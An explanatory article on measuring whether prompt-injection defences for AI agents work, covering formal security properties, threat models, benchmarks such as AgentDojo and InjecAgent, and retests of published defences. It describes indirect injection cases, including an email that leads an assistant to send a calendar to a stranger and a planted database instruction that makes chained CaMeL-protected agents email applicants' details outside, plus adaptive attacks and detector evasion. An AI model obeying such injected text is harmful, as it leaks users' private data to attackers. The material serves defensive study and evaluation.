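# Measurable security properties for showing that defences in AI agent systems work

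## Agents, attacks and the claim that a defence works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools through which it acts, such as an email account, a web browser or a program that runs code. Most useful tasks require an agent to read text written by strangers, who can sometimes word it so that the agent acts for them instead of for its user. Researchers and companies have proposed dozens of defences. Each should guarantee some security property, which is a precise condition on the agent's behaviour, such as never sending a message to an address the user has not approved. Researchers can check whether a defence guarantees its property partly by experiment and partly by proof, which establish different things.

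### The agent loop

The word "agent" had no agreed meaning for years, and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still treats the definition as unsettled. The software developer Simon Willison gives a short, usable definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

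Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and calendar and send replies, and the user asks it to answer Maria's question about meeting next week. A program called the harness puts the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into the model's input. The model outputs a tool call, which is a single request to act through a tool, with its arguments. In this case, the first call is to fetch the newest email from Maria. The harness executes the call and appends the text of the email to the input. The model runs again on the longer input and outputs a call for next week's calendar. Once the calendar has been added to the input, the model outputs a call to send a reply, specifying the recipient and the text. The loop stops when the model outputs a final message to the user. Because the model only produces text and the harness acts on it, ordinary software can block a call before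 it is executed.

By the time the reply goes out, the model's input contains text from the developer, the user, Maria and whoever wrote the calendar entries. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Developers label each piece of text. For example, they put an email inside tags that mark it as tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models do not track these labels reliably. They cite earlier experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

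Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before any outside input enters. Language models can't use the same solution because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from content, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

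### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a stranger sends the same user an email containing instructions to send the week's calendar to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the harness fetches it and adds the stranger's text to the model's input. If the model's next output is a call to the send tool with that address, the attack has succeeded. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for its user. The stranger needed only the user's email address, not a password or access to the model.

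David C compares the agent to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges for them. In the worst case, he says, the attacker effectively has direct access to the agent's tools. With the email assistant, the attacker could then read the inbox and calendar and write to anyone in the user's name. The Frontier Model Forum brief attributes the danger to a combination of three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has all three by design. Removing any one would prevent the theft of the calendar but would also make the assistant much less useful.

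A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to get past the model's safety training and obtain something its developer forbids. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted text with untrusted text (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Prompt injection can also be direct, meaning that the user types the overriding instructions.

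A defence against jailbreaks treats the user as the possible attacker, while a defence against indirect injection judges everything the agent does against the user's request. A good score on jailbreak tests is therefore weak evidence about injection. A model that reliably declines to help build a weapon may still follow an injected instruction to forward a calendar to a stranger, because forwarding a calendar is not in itself forbidden.

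### Two families of defence

A model-level defence relies on a learned model's judgement. The developer may add a warning to the prompt, mark outside text to show its origin, train the model to disregard instructions in tool output, or install a classifier that screens each email before the assistant reads it. Terminology varies, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) reserves "model-level" for changes to the model and groups prompts and text filters separately. But all these methods succeed only as often as a neural network judges correctly, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such approaches generally provide no hard guarantee.

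Enforcement outside the model is ordinary software that allows or denies the agent's tool calls by fixed rules, regardless of what an email has caused the model to attempt. A rule for the email assistant could permit messages only to people in the user's address book. Xiang and colleagues give similar examples, such as allowing money transfers only to verified contacts. Security specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend denying every tool call unless a rule expressly permits it, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

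Progent and CaMeL are two systems of this kind that come up often. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of privileges. In CaMeL, one model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. A separate interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call, while another model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. The families overlap somewhat, since in Progent's usual configuration a language model writes the rules that the software enforces. Xiang and colleagues think that some decisions will always need a learned model, and would confine it to narrow questions about structured input.

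### The four parts of a claim

Neither family is enough to make the unqualified claim "this defence works" true or false. For example, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security vendor LaunchSafe, tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. The average attack success rate, here the share of attacked scenarios in which the attacker reached their goal, fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, tested an adapted version of Progent with five models and 200 combinations of attack and task, and found no detectable reduction from the undefended baseline. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation. Both results may well be correct, because the experiments used different models, attacks and versions of the software.

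A claim that a defence works is worth arguing about only if it includes a security property, a threat model, a measured quantity or a proof, and the amount of usefulness the agent loses because of the defence.

Without a defined security property, nobody can say what would count as a failure of a defence. Suppose a hostile email reaches the assistant and no message goes out, but the summary shown to the user now contains a false statement that the attacker wanted there. A defence meant only to control tool calls has not failed in this case. Narisetty and colleagues observe that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this sort of harm, but a buyer told only that CaMeL "defeats prompt injection" would not know that. Or suppose the user asks the assistant to send some notes to a colleague whose address is in an email. An attacker who can alter that address can redirect the notes without adding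 a tool call, even if the assistant follows its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore separate control-flow integrity, which confines the agent to a plan made from trusted information, from rules about the data used in the plan's calls.

A threat model is a description of what the attacker controls, knows and sees, and what resources he has. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the whole design including the defence, and can keep refining his attempts, but cannot alter the model's weights or the enforcement software. They treat what the user types as trusted, though this trust can be misplaced, since a user may paste a stranger's text into his request. Suppose a vendor's filter screens the body of every incoming email, but the assistant also reads calendar invitations, which strangers can send. Without a threat model, nobody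 can tell whether the invitations are a gap in the defence or outside its scope. Nobody can tell either whether the filter should withstand one email or ten thousand, or an attacker who learns after each attempt whether it worked.

CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent assumes that the request the agent receives is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues made this assumption false by connecting agents, without changing anything inside them. They used three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one that coordinated, one that queried a database of job applicants and one that sent notifications. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database did not change the plans of the coordinating agent or the database agent, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats whatever it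 receives as its user's words, and it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

A vendor who has named a property and a threat model must still show how far the defence achieves that property. For a model-level defence, the evidence is usually a rate, because nobody can derive a neural network's output on every possible email. For enforcement outside the model, a proof is sometimes possible. If every send request passes through the address-book check, and nothing an outsider writes can change the address book, then no email, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, can cause a message to an unlisted address. The proof fails if the assistant has a tool for saving new contacts, because an email might then get it to add an address. When a product comes with neither a number nor an argument like this, David C seems right to advise buyers to beware of anything that claims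 to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

An assistant that refuses every request is secure against every attacker, but useless. Real defences also make agents less useful, though to a lesser degree. In the LaunchSafe test, switching on Progent reduced utility under attack (the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly while under attack) from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. On the office tasks, utility fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, even though no attack succeeded without a defence and Progent therefore had nothing to prevent. These are preliminary results on one weak model with eight user tasks per application, so the absolute figures should not be applied to stronger agents. However, *INFUSE* also reports a loss of utility with its own version of Progent, of 64–75%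 relative to the baseline on three of the four models for which it has measurements.

The loss is greatest on tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads, such as "if this email is a meeting request, put it in my calendar". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most cannot support such tasks and that 33 add computation. Benchmarks can hide this loss if they include few of these tasks. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions along the way. A defence that fails all six would lose only about 6% of the benchmark, even though such tasks could be most of the work for an assistant that handles incoming mail.

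### Known attacks and attack classes

A claim with all four parts can be about either a list of known attacks or an attack class, which is a set of attacks defined by a shared channel or effect. Examples of classes are everything a stranger could put in an email and every attack that discloses the calendar to an outsider. If a tester runs a thousand recorded injections against the email assistant and all of them fail, he has learned only that those thousand fail. The claim about the class covers every text that anyone could write. Because testers can't try them all, proving the claim requires an argument about how the failed attacks relate to the untried texts, whereas one successful attack is enough to refute it.

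New attacks can succeed far more often than those already in a benchmark. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of a Claude model from October 2024 that had done well against existing injections. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is long out of date, and the percentages don't apply to current models. But testing against any fixed list of attacks invites the inference that failed here, that a model which resists known attacks will also resist new ones.

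A longer list of attacks helps less than one might expect. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many of the attacks found may be variants of a single attack, in which case a thousand failed attacks count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. The reason the attacks fail also matters. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises familiar attack patterns from one that identifies where a piece of text came from. Both score alike on familiar attacks, but only the second should be expected to hold up against unfamiliar ones. They believe that current defences rely mostly on familiarity.

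Defences enforced outside the model have the same problem when the evidence for them is a test score. On a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built for chained agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately. The 0.2% does not show that such a system is secure, because the same researchers got the applicants' details out of three agents protected this way. They also argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, every chained system of this design with at least one untrusted tool violates control-flow integrity.

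## How a security property of an agent is defined

The log of one run is enough to refute some claimed security properties, but no single log, however detailed, can refute a property that concerns how the agent would have behaved if its user's data had been different. Several recent definitions also depend on facts about a neural network that nobody can yet establish reliably, such as which email caused an action.

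### Conditions on a single run

A trace is the ordered record of what the agent read and which tools it called, with what arguments, during a run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A similar rule for the email assistant is that no message goes to an address the user did not name.

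Both rules are safety properties in the technical sense that a violation happens at a definite point in the run and cannot be undone later. Once the assistant has sent a message to a stranger, the trace violates the rule whatever the assistant does next. An address-book check can therefore enforce the address rule by blocking the call before the message is sent. A requirement that every request eventually gets an answer is not a safety property, because the answer could still come after any finite log ends.

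Checking the address rule requires a log that covers every route by which the assistant can send something, including calendar invitations and document-sharing notices, which also reach people by email. It also requires a definition of what counts as naming an address. A user who writes "reply to Maria" has named a person, and if the assistant takes Maria's address from the email thread, an attacker may have put it there.

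The rule also doesn't restrict what a message contains, so a reply to Maria passes whether it proposes one hour or includes the whole calendar. A filter could search outgoing messages for text copied from calendar entries, but it would miss paraphrases and anything Maria can work out from the hours the assistant offers. A rule that nothing about the calendar reaches Maria has to be defined by how the reply depends on the calendar.

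### Conditions that compare runs

Noninterference is the requirement that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret inputs. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for systems whose users hold different security clearances. In a common version for deterministic programs, it applies to every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′), then obs(t) = obs(t′)

Here low(t) is the set of public inputs to run t, and obs(t) is what the observer receives. For example, if the calendar is secret and Maria is the observer, the same email from her must get the same reply whatever the calendar contains.

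A single run cannot show a violation. Suppose the log shows that the assistant opened the calendar and then offered Maria Tuesday at ten. The assistant may have read the calendar but still offered the time it offers everyone. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second system that always outputs the secret bit reveals it every time. Each run of the second system could also have come from the random one, so any test that checks runs one at a time and passes the random system must also pass the second. Clarkson and Schneider therefore classify such requirements as hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of traces a system can produce.

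Two runs are enough to show that a program violates the version of noninterference given above, so it is a "2-safety" property. One way to check such a property is self-composition, which treats two copies of the program as a single program and checks that public values that are equal at the start are also equal at the end. A tester can do something similar by giving the assistant the same email twice, with a different calendar each time. If the assistant is deterministic, any difference between the replies proves a violation, but matching replies rule one out only for the calendars tried.

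Most agents are not deterministic, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two replies may differ even when nothing has leaked. The tester therefore has to run the agent many times with each calendar and compare the two distributions of replies. For the same reason, the noninterference guarantee in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for agent programs, is only probabilistic. The guarantee also does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

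Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that a guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. A single run always satisfies the condition because there is no other run for it to differ from, so a guard that never flags an acceptable run can never flag any run. The result does not rule out guards that tolerate false alarms. For example, a guard could block every message once the assistant has opened the calendar, which would stop the leak but also every useful reply.

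Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails and found that none compares runs. They also gave nine language models a violation that a solver had constructed. The models almost always approved it when shown one action at a time, but flagged it when shown both runs together.

### The reply to a meeting request

Strict noninterference rules out useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. The reply is useful because it depends on the calendar, but that dependence violates noninterference. To comply, the assistant would have to send the same reply whatever the calendar contained.

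Requirements about trust have the same difficulty. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for controlling information in long-lived agents, distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps sensitive data from reaching unauthorized destinations, from integrity, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input. If the developer required trustworthy input for every calendar change, the assistant could not add a meeting at a stranger's request.

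Declassification is the usual remedy. A policy names the information that the system may release, and noninterference applies to the rest. Pandey and colleagues write this as another condition on every pair of runs:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here hi(t) is the sensitive context, D extracts the part of it that the agent may reveal, and α extracts the parts of the outgoing message that matter to the policy. For an assistant that may share its user's availability, D gives the free or busy status of each slot and omits the reasons, while α extracts the slots offered, any reasons given, the level of detail and the recipient. Suppose two calendars differ only in that one has a team meeting on Tuesday at two and the other has a confidential interview at that time. The assistant must offer the same slots in both cases. If it also avoids the hour after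 the interview but not the hour after the meeting, it violates the policy, although neither message looks wrong by itself.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) says declassification makes the exceptions explicit and auditable, but someone has to write them. Pandey and colleagues concede that choosing D and α for a realistic workflow can take substantial human judgement. If α discards too much, every assistant passes, and if D includes too much, the policy permits the leak. *SPA* similarly warns that when a system has elaborate rules for each tool, its guarantees depend on those rules being correct and complete.

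The right policy also changes with the task. A stranger who wants a meeting needs only the free times, while the user's accountant may need the client names behind last month's appointments. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast agents with phone apps, whose developers can declare permissions in advance because an app performs a fixed set of tasks. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change after text from strangers may have entered the agent's context. Clearing the context first is secure, but the agent loses what it had gathered.

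Even a correct release policy may fail to identify an attack. Dongol objects that such a policy describes what the agent may disclose, not what an injection adds. Suppose a stranger's email contains no meeting request but gets the assistant to send the user's free times. The assistant has exceeded its task, since the user authorised replies only to meeting requests, but the stranger could have learned the same information through an ordinary request. This is not a leak under relative security, Dongol's own criterion, which compares the agent with a copy that never obeys untrusted text. It would be a leak if the email also extracted a private reset code, because no honest request would have produced the code.

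Dongol compares this with robust declassification, an older criterion under which an attacker must not be able to influence what the system releases. An assistant that answers meeting requests violates that criterion even when every request is honest, because the sender's email affects whether the assistant shares the calendar. The designers can avoid the violation only by explicitly endorsing the test for a meeting request as trustworthy.

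### Four properties and five oracles

The same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it and why, an idea familiar from contextual integrity in privacy theory. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define security for an action together with its execution context. The context consists of the user's prompt, the earlier actions and their results (the trajectory), the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the set of authenticated sources, and a graph of which sources may access or influence which others. An action is secure in its context if four properties hold:

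- Task alignment: the user's objective is one the agent may pursue, and the trajectory so far serves it. A cooking assistant that starts browsing flight prices fails.
- Action alignment: the individual action serves the objective. A cooking assistant that looks up the user's medical records when asked to suggest recipes fails, even if the rest of the run is about food.
- Source authorization: every input that acted as an instruction for the action came from an authenticated source.
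- Data isolation: the graph permits each piece of information in a tool call to go from its source to the destination of the call. An assistant that mentions one user's grocery budget to another user fails.

Checking these properties requires five functions. Siu and colleagues call them oracles because the paper specifies what each one must return but not how to build it. One extracts the objective from the user's prompt. Two more judge whether the trajectory and the next action serve that objective. The fourth, source attribution, maps each input to its source. The fifth, instruction attribution, identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for a given action.

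Ordinary software can do part of source attribution, because the harness can label each text with the tool that returned it. But once the model has combined several texts into a new sentence, the labels do not show which of them the sentence draws on. Siu and colleagues say that determining this would require solving the problem of tracking information through neural networks. Language models can approximate the judgements about objectives by reading the agent's log, though they may judge inconsistently or fail on hostile input.

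Instruction attribution is the furthest from being achieved. Siu and colleagues call it an open problem in interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its output. Methods based on the model's attention weights or estimates of each input's influence give only coarse results. A model can output an explanation of which instruction it followed, but that explanation may be an after-the-fact rationalisation.

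Dongol describes AttriGuard, a system that replays the agent on weakened versions of what the agent had read and blocks a call that does not recur. This method also compares runs, and it gives evidence that the blocked call depended on the outside content. Dependence does not show that the content instructed the agent, however, since the reply to an honest meeting request also depends on the request. Siu and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw in their own definition, which treats each input as either an instruction or not, although influence comes in degrees.

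Siu and colleagues' combined formula does not need this oracle, apparently by accident. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells a shopping assistant which of the user's payment methods to use. They count this as a violation of source authorization, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. But they want the assistant to follow a recipe's oven temperature, which also comes from an unauthenticated source, so the formula waives source authorization whenever the action serves the task. The formula also separately requires every action to serve the task, so any action that meets this requirement gets the waiver, and source authorization rules out no further actions. As written, the formula lets the website choose the payment method unless data isolation forbids it. Instruction attribution still helps to separate an injection from the agent's own mistake, because Siu and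 colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an action that fails to serve the task and follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source.

The paper cites published AgentDojo results as evidence that the judgements about objectives matter most. An injection detector and a tool filter, which it describes as checking consistency with the task, cut successful attacks by 86% and 88%. Defences that only mark the outside text or repeat the user's prompt cut them by at most 28%. This support is weak, because the detector also reduced benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, and because the paper's discussion of source authorization includes filters that scan inputs for instructions.

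Siu and colleagues fitted the attacks documented in 87 papers to their four properties, but they accept that new attacks may require others. Sequences of actions are a known gap. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later make the repository public, and each action could pass by itself. A more basic problem is that benchmarks generally do not specify which sources are authenticated or which flows of information are permitted, and nobody can score an agent against these definitions without that information.

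### Properties that a simple program can score

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures three narrower properties. Instruction integrity means that untrusted text does not change the user's task. Retrieval confidentiality, which is close to data isolation, means that the reply does not reveal records outside the caller's permissions. Capability integrity means that the agent does not select an action that the policy excludes. This partly covers action alignment, but it uses a fixed list of permitted actions instead of judging whether an action serves the task. A program can check actions against the list exactly, but this check will miss a permitted action with a harmful purpose, such as a send call to an attacker's address, unless the list also restricts the arguments.

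All three properties are cases of one definition, a version of noninterference that allows for permitted leakage. If a hostile text and a harmless one convey the same permitted information, the probability of a specified bad event may differ between them by at most a small amount, ε. Because the definition concerns a single yes-or-no event, a tester can estimate the difference by counting how often the event occurs, without comparing whole replies.

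In the experiments, the bad event is the appearance of a marker, a unique string that the agent has no legitimate reason to output. A marker in the reply proves a violation, but its absence does not rule one out, because the model may have paraphrased the secret. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this limit. The capability test likewise searches the model's text for the name of a forbidden action and does not execute anything.

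The experiment consisted of 576 runs with two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, half with hostile text and half with matched harmless text. The models produced no markers in the harmless half. In the hostile half, the marker rate averaged over the three properties was 37.5% with no defence and 43.8% with delimiters that labelled the untrusted text as data. The rate was zero with a combination of filters that removed every marker before the model received the text, which is unsurprising because a model is very unlikely to invent a string it has never received. On instruction integrity, the models produced no markers even without a defence, so the zeros in that test can't be used to judge the defences.

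Alpay and Alpay also record whether each marker was still in the model's input. This lets readers distinguish a defence that removed the hostile text from one that left it there and relied on the model to ignore it.

### Clicks and keystrokes

All these definitions assume a record of meaningful actions, such as a send call with a recipient. Many browser agents instead act through clicks and keystrokes. A click at one point on the screen may send a message on one page and delete a file on another. The agent may have typed the recipient's name several steps earlier and let the website complete the address. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write policies about clicks and keystrokes. Such policies are brittle, and a rule like "do not disclose the calendar" can't be checked against a list of screen coordinates. Security engineers call this mismatch the semantic gap. Android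 avoids it by checking permissions when an app requests something from a protected service.

One way to narrow the gap is to add a layer that carries more meaning and that other software can analyse, such as the programs in CaMeL or the code in FIDES, a system that labels data by trust and confidentiality. Christodorescu and colleagues note that this design depends on tools that already have a clear meaning, so it does not help an agent that has only a mouse and a keyboard.

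Another way is to use an existing layer where the agent's actions already have a clear meaning. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, applies its policies to the HTTP messages that the browser exchanges with a website. Whatever the agent clicked, sending an email normally produces a request that contains the recipient and the text. Each website's developers have to describe what its requests mean. Deriving the right policy from the user's plain-language instructions is still an open problem, so the work of writing a policy for each task remains.

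### One email under each definition

Suppose the user has told the assistant to send free times to anyone who asks for a meeting, and the permission graph allows calendar data to go to outside correspondents. A stranger sends an email that doesn't ask for a meeting but contains an instruction to send the free times, and the assistant sends them to the stranger. The table shows whether this reply is a violation under each definition, and whether the same reply to an honest meeting request is one. If both are violations, the definition rules out the service the user wanted as well as the attack.

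| Definition | Reply to the injected instruction | Reply to an honest request | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message to an address the user did not name | Violation | Violation | The user named no address |
| Noninterference | Violation | Violation | Both replies depend on the calendar |
| Declassification of free and busy times to any correspondent | No violation | No violation | The reply contains only what the policy releases |
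| Task alignment | No violation | No violation | Before replying, the assistant had only read the email and the calendar |
| Action alignment, and the combined formula | Violation | No violation | The user wanted replies only to meeting requests |
| Source authorization without the waiver | Violation | Violation, if the request counts as an instruction | The stranger is not an authenticated source |
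| Data isolation | No violation | No violation | The graph permits the flow |
| Instruction integrity | Violation | No violation | The email changed the task, though a search for markers would find nothing |
| Retrieval confidentiality | No violation | No violation | The calendar belongs to the assistant's own user |
| Capability integrity | No violation | No violation | The policy permits the assistant to send replies |

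## What benchmarks with fixed attacks measure

Nobody can yet build the oracles that the fuller definitions need, so benchmark designers choose failures that ordinary code can detect, such as a message in the outbox addressed to the attacker. Most published figures for defences come from these benchmarks, whose designers chose the attacks before anyone had built the defence being tested. The figures are easy to reproduce, but readers can easily misinterpret them.

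### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test bed with four simulated environments: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment is a set of data objects, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, with invented but plausible contents. The agent reads and changes these objects through 74 tools. The tools affect only the simulation, so no one is harmed if an agent empties a bank account.

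A user task is a request in plain language, for example to count the appointments on a given day. An injection task is a goal for the attacker, such as having a security code sent to an outside address. The designers marked places in the data where a stranger could realistically put text, such as the body of an email, and the harness inserts the attack there. For each user task they recorded a correct sequence of tool calls, which lets them put the attack in something the agent will read. An attack in an email the agent never opens would fail whatever the defence.

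After each run, two short programs score the result. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task by examining its answer and comparing the environment before and after the run. The other checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, for instance by searching the outbox for a message to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

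The 2024 version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. The designers paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 240 office cases, 105 Slack cases, 140 travel cases and 144 banking cases, for a total of 629. Later versions are larger. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government adaptation, added office tasks in which the attacker steals data in bulk, and the original project has since adopted them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs. These totals overstate the variety of attacks, since the 240 office cases in the 2024 version share six attacker goals.

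An attack can also fail because the agent is too weak to carry it out. In one travel task, the attack requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two, and the checking program counts that as a failure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked. AgentDojo therefore includes a control, in which the tester gives the agent the injection task as if the user had asked for it. If an agent can complete only 40% of the injection tasks on request, and attacks succeed in 30% of cases, the agent has resisted very little.

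*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, each of which starts partway through a run. The harness gives the agent a history in which it has already fetched an email or product review containing the injection. For 30 of the attacker instructions, the attack succeeds if the agent's next tool call is the harmful one, such as a money transfer. For the other 32, the agent must fetch private data, which GPT-4 makes up, and then send it to the attacker. This design is easy to extend, but it does not test the agent's own planning.

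Zhan and colleagues also found that incomplete attacker instructions can make agents look secure by accident. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of their benchmark's instructions, and about 30% lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale of bitcoin. An agent would have stopped to ask for the missing detail, and the scorer would have recorded a failed attack. Zhan and colleagues corrected these drafts by hand.

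### The basic rates

Three rates describe an agent, with or without a defence:

- Attack success rate: the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.
- Benign utility: the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack: the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly. AgentDojo also requires that the attack has had no side effects.

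Attack success rate and utility under attack need not add up to 100%, because an agent that stops work when it meets a suspicious email fails its user without obeying the attacker. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work still succeeds in that case, so Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the share of attacked cases that the agent fails for any reason.

A detector also has a false-positive rate, the share of clean texts that it flags, and a false-negative rate, the share of contaminated texts that it lets through.

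The hypothetical results below, for two filters protecting an email assistant, show why the attack success rate is not enough by itself. Each task requires one genuine email, and each attacked case adds one hostile email. Both filters withhold any email they flag.

| Setup | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
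| No filter | – | – | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Filter A | 3% | 10% | 3% | 78% | 75% |
| Filter B | 80% | 3% | 1% | 16% | 16% |

Filter B has the lowest attack success rate but is the worst choice. If one task in a thousand meets an attack, then over 100,000 tasks about three attacks succeed with Filter A and one with Filter B, but the assistant completes about 78,000 tasks with Filter A and only 16,000 with Filter B. A user who would give up those 62,000 extra tasks to avoid two attacks should also be willing to give up the remaining 16,000 to avoid the last one, and so would do better to switch the assistant off. Filter A also flags about 3,000 clean emails over the same period, compared with about 90 hostile ones, so 97% of its alarms are false.

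The detector in the AgentDojo experiments had a milder form of Filter B's fault. It reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to about 8%, but its false alarms cut the agent's benign utility by more than a third. A simpler defence, in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside text, lowered the attack success rate slightly further, to 7.5%. It worked largely because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs the agent to send or change something. In 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so this defence offers no protection in those cases. Such cases would be far more common for an assistant that mostly answers email.

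The choice of tasks also affects utility figures. *AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's structure but includes only user tasks that require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Such tasks are rare in AgentDojo.

### A retest of five published defences

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested five defences whose developers had reported good results, and criticised the developers' tests. Some developers had measured attack success mainly with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Some had measured usefulness by having a strong model judge whether the defended model's answers were better than a reference model's. If the reference model is weak, a model damaged by the defence can still often be judged better.

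The retest used text tasks without tools. The model received an instruction and some data that contained a second task from the attacker. One dataset, OpenPromptInjection, has 4,900 combinations of tasks such as spam detection and summarising. The other, MMLU-PI, has 1,000 combinations of multiple-choice exam questions. Because some tasks have graded scores, Jia and colleagues report the model's average score on the attacker's task, from 0 to 1, instead of a success rate.

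Two of the five defences were detectors. One of them, Attention Tracker, looks for signs that the model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to an injected one. It had an AUC of 1.00 on both datasets. AUC, the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, is the probability that a detector gives a random contaminated text a higher suspicion score than a random clean text. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1.00 means that practically every contaminated text scores higher than every clean one. But a detector in use flags texts by comparing their scores with a fixed cut-off, and AUC does not measure how well that cut-off separates the two groups. Attention Tracker made no errors on OpenPromptInjection, but on MMLU-PI it missed 69% of the contaminated texts, though it raised no false alarms.

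An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that on one dataset clean texts score up to 0.2 and contaminated ones at least 0.6, and the developer sets the cut-off at 0.5. On another dataset, clean texts score up to 0.1 and contaminated ones between 0.3 and 0.6. The ranking is still perfect, but most of the contaminated texts fall below the cut-off. Anyone with labelled attacks from the second dataset could lower the cut-off to catch them, but the operator of an email assistant has no labelled attacks from future emails.

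The other detector, Meta's PromptGuard, missed no attacks and had an AUC of 0.92 on OpenPromptInjection, but it flagged 89% of the clean texts there and 84% of those in MMLU-PI. Its flags therefore did little to distinguish attacks from clean text.

Jia and colleagues then attacked Attention Tracker with text they had optimised to evade it. They had access to the weights of the small model the detector uses. The false-negative rate rose to between 66% and 96% on OpenPromptInjection, depending on how much of the text they could alter, and to 100% on MMLU-PI. Every text that evaded the detector also got the model to do the attacker's task.

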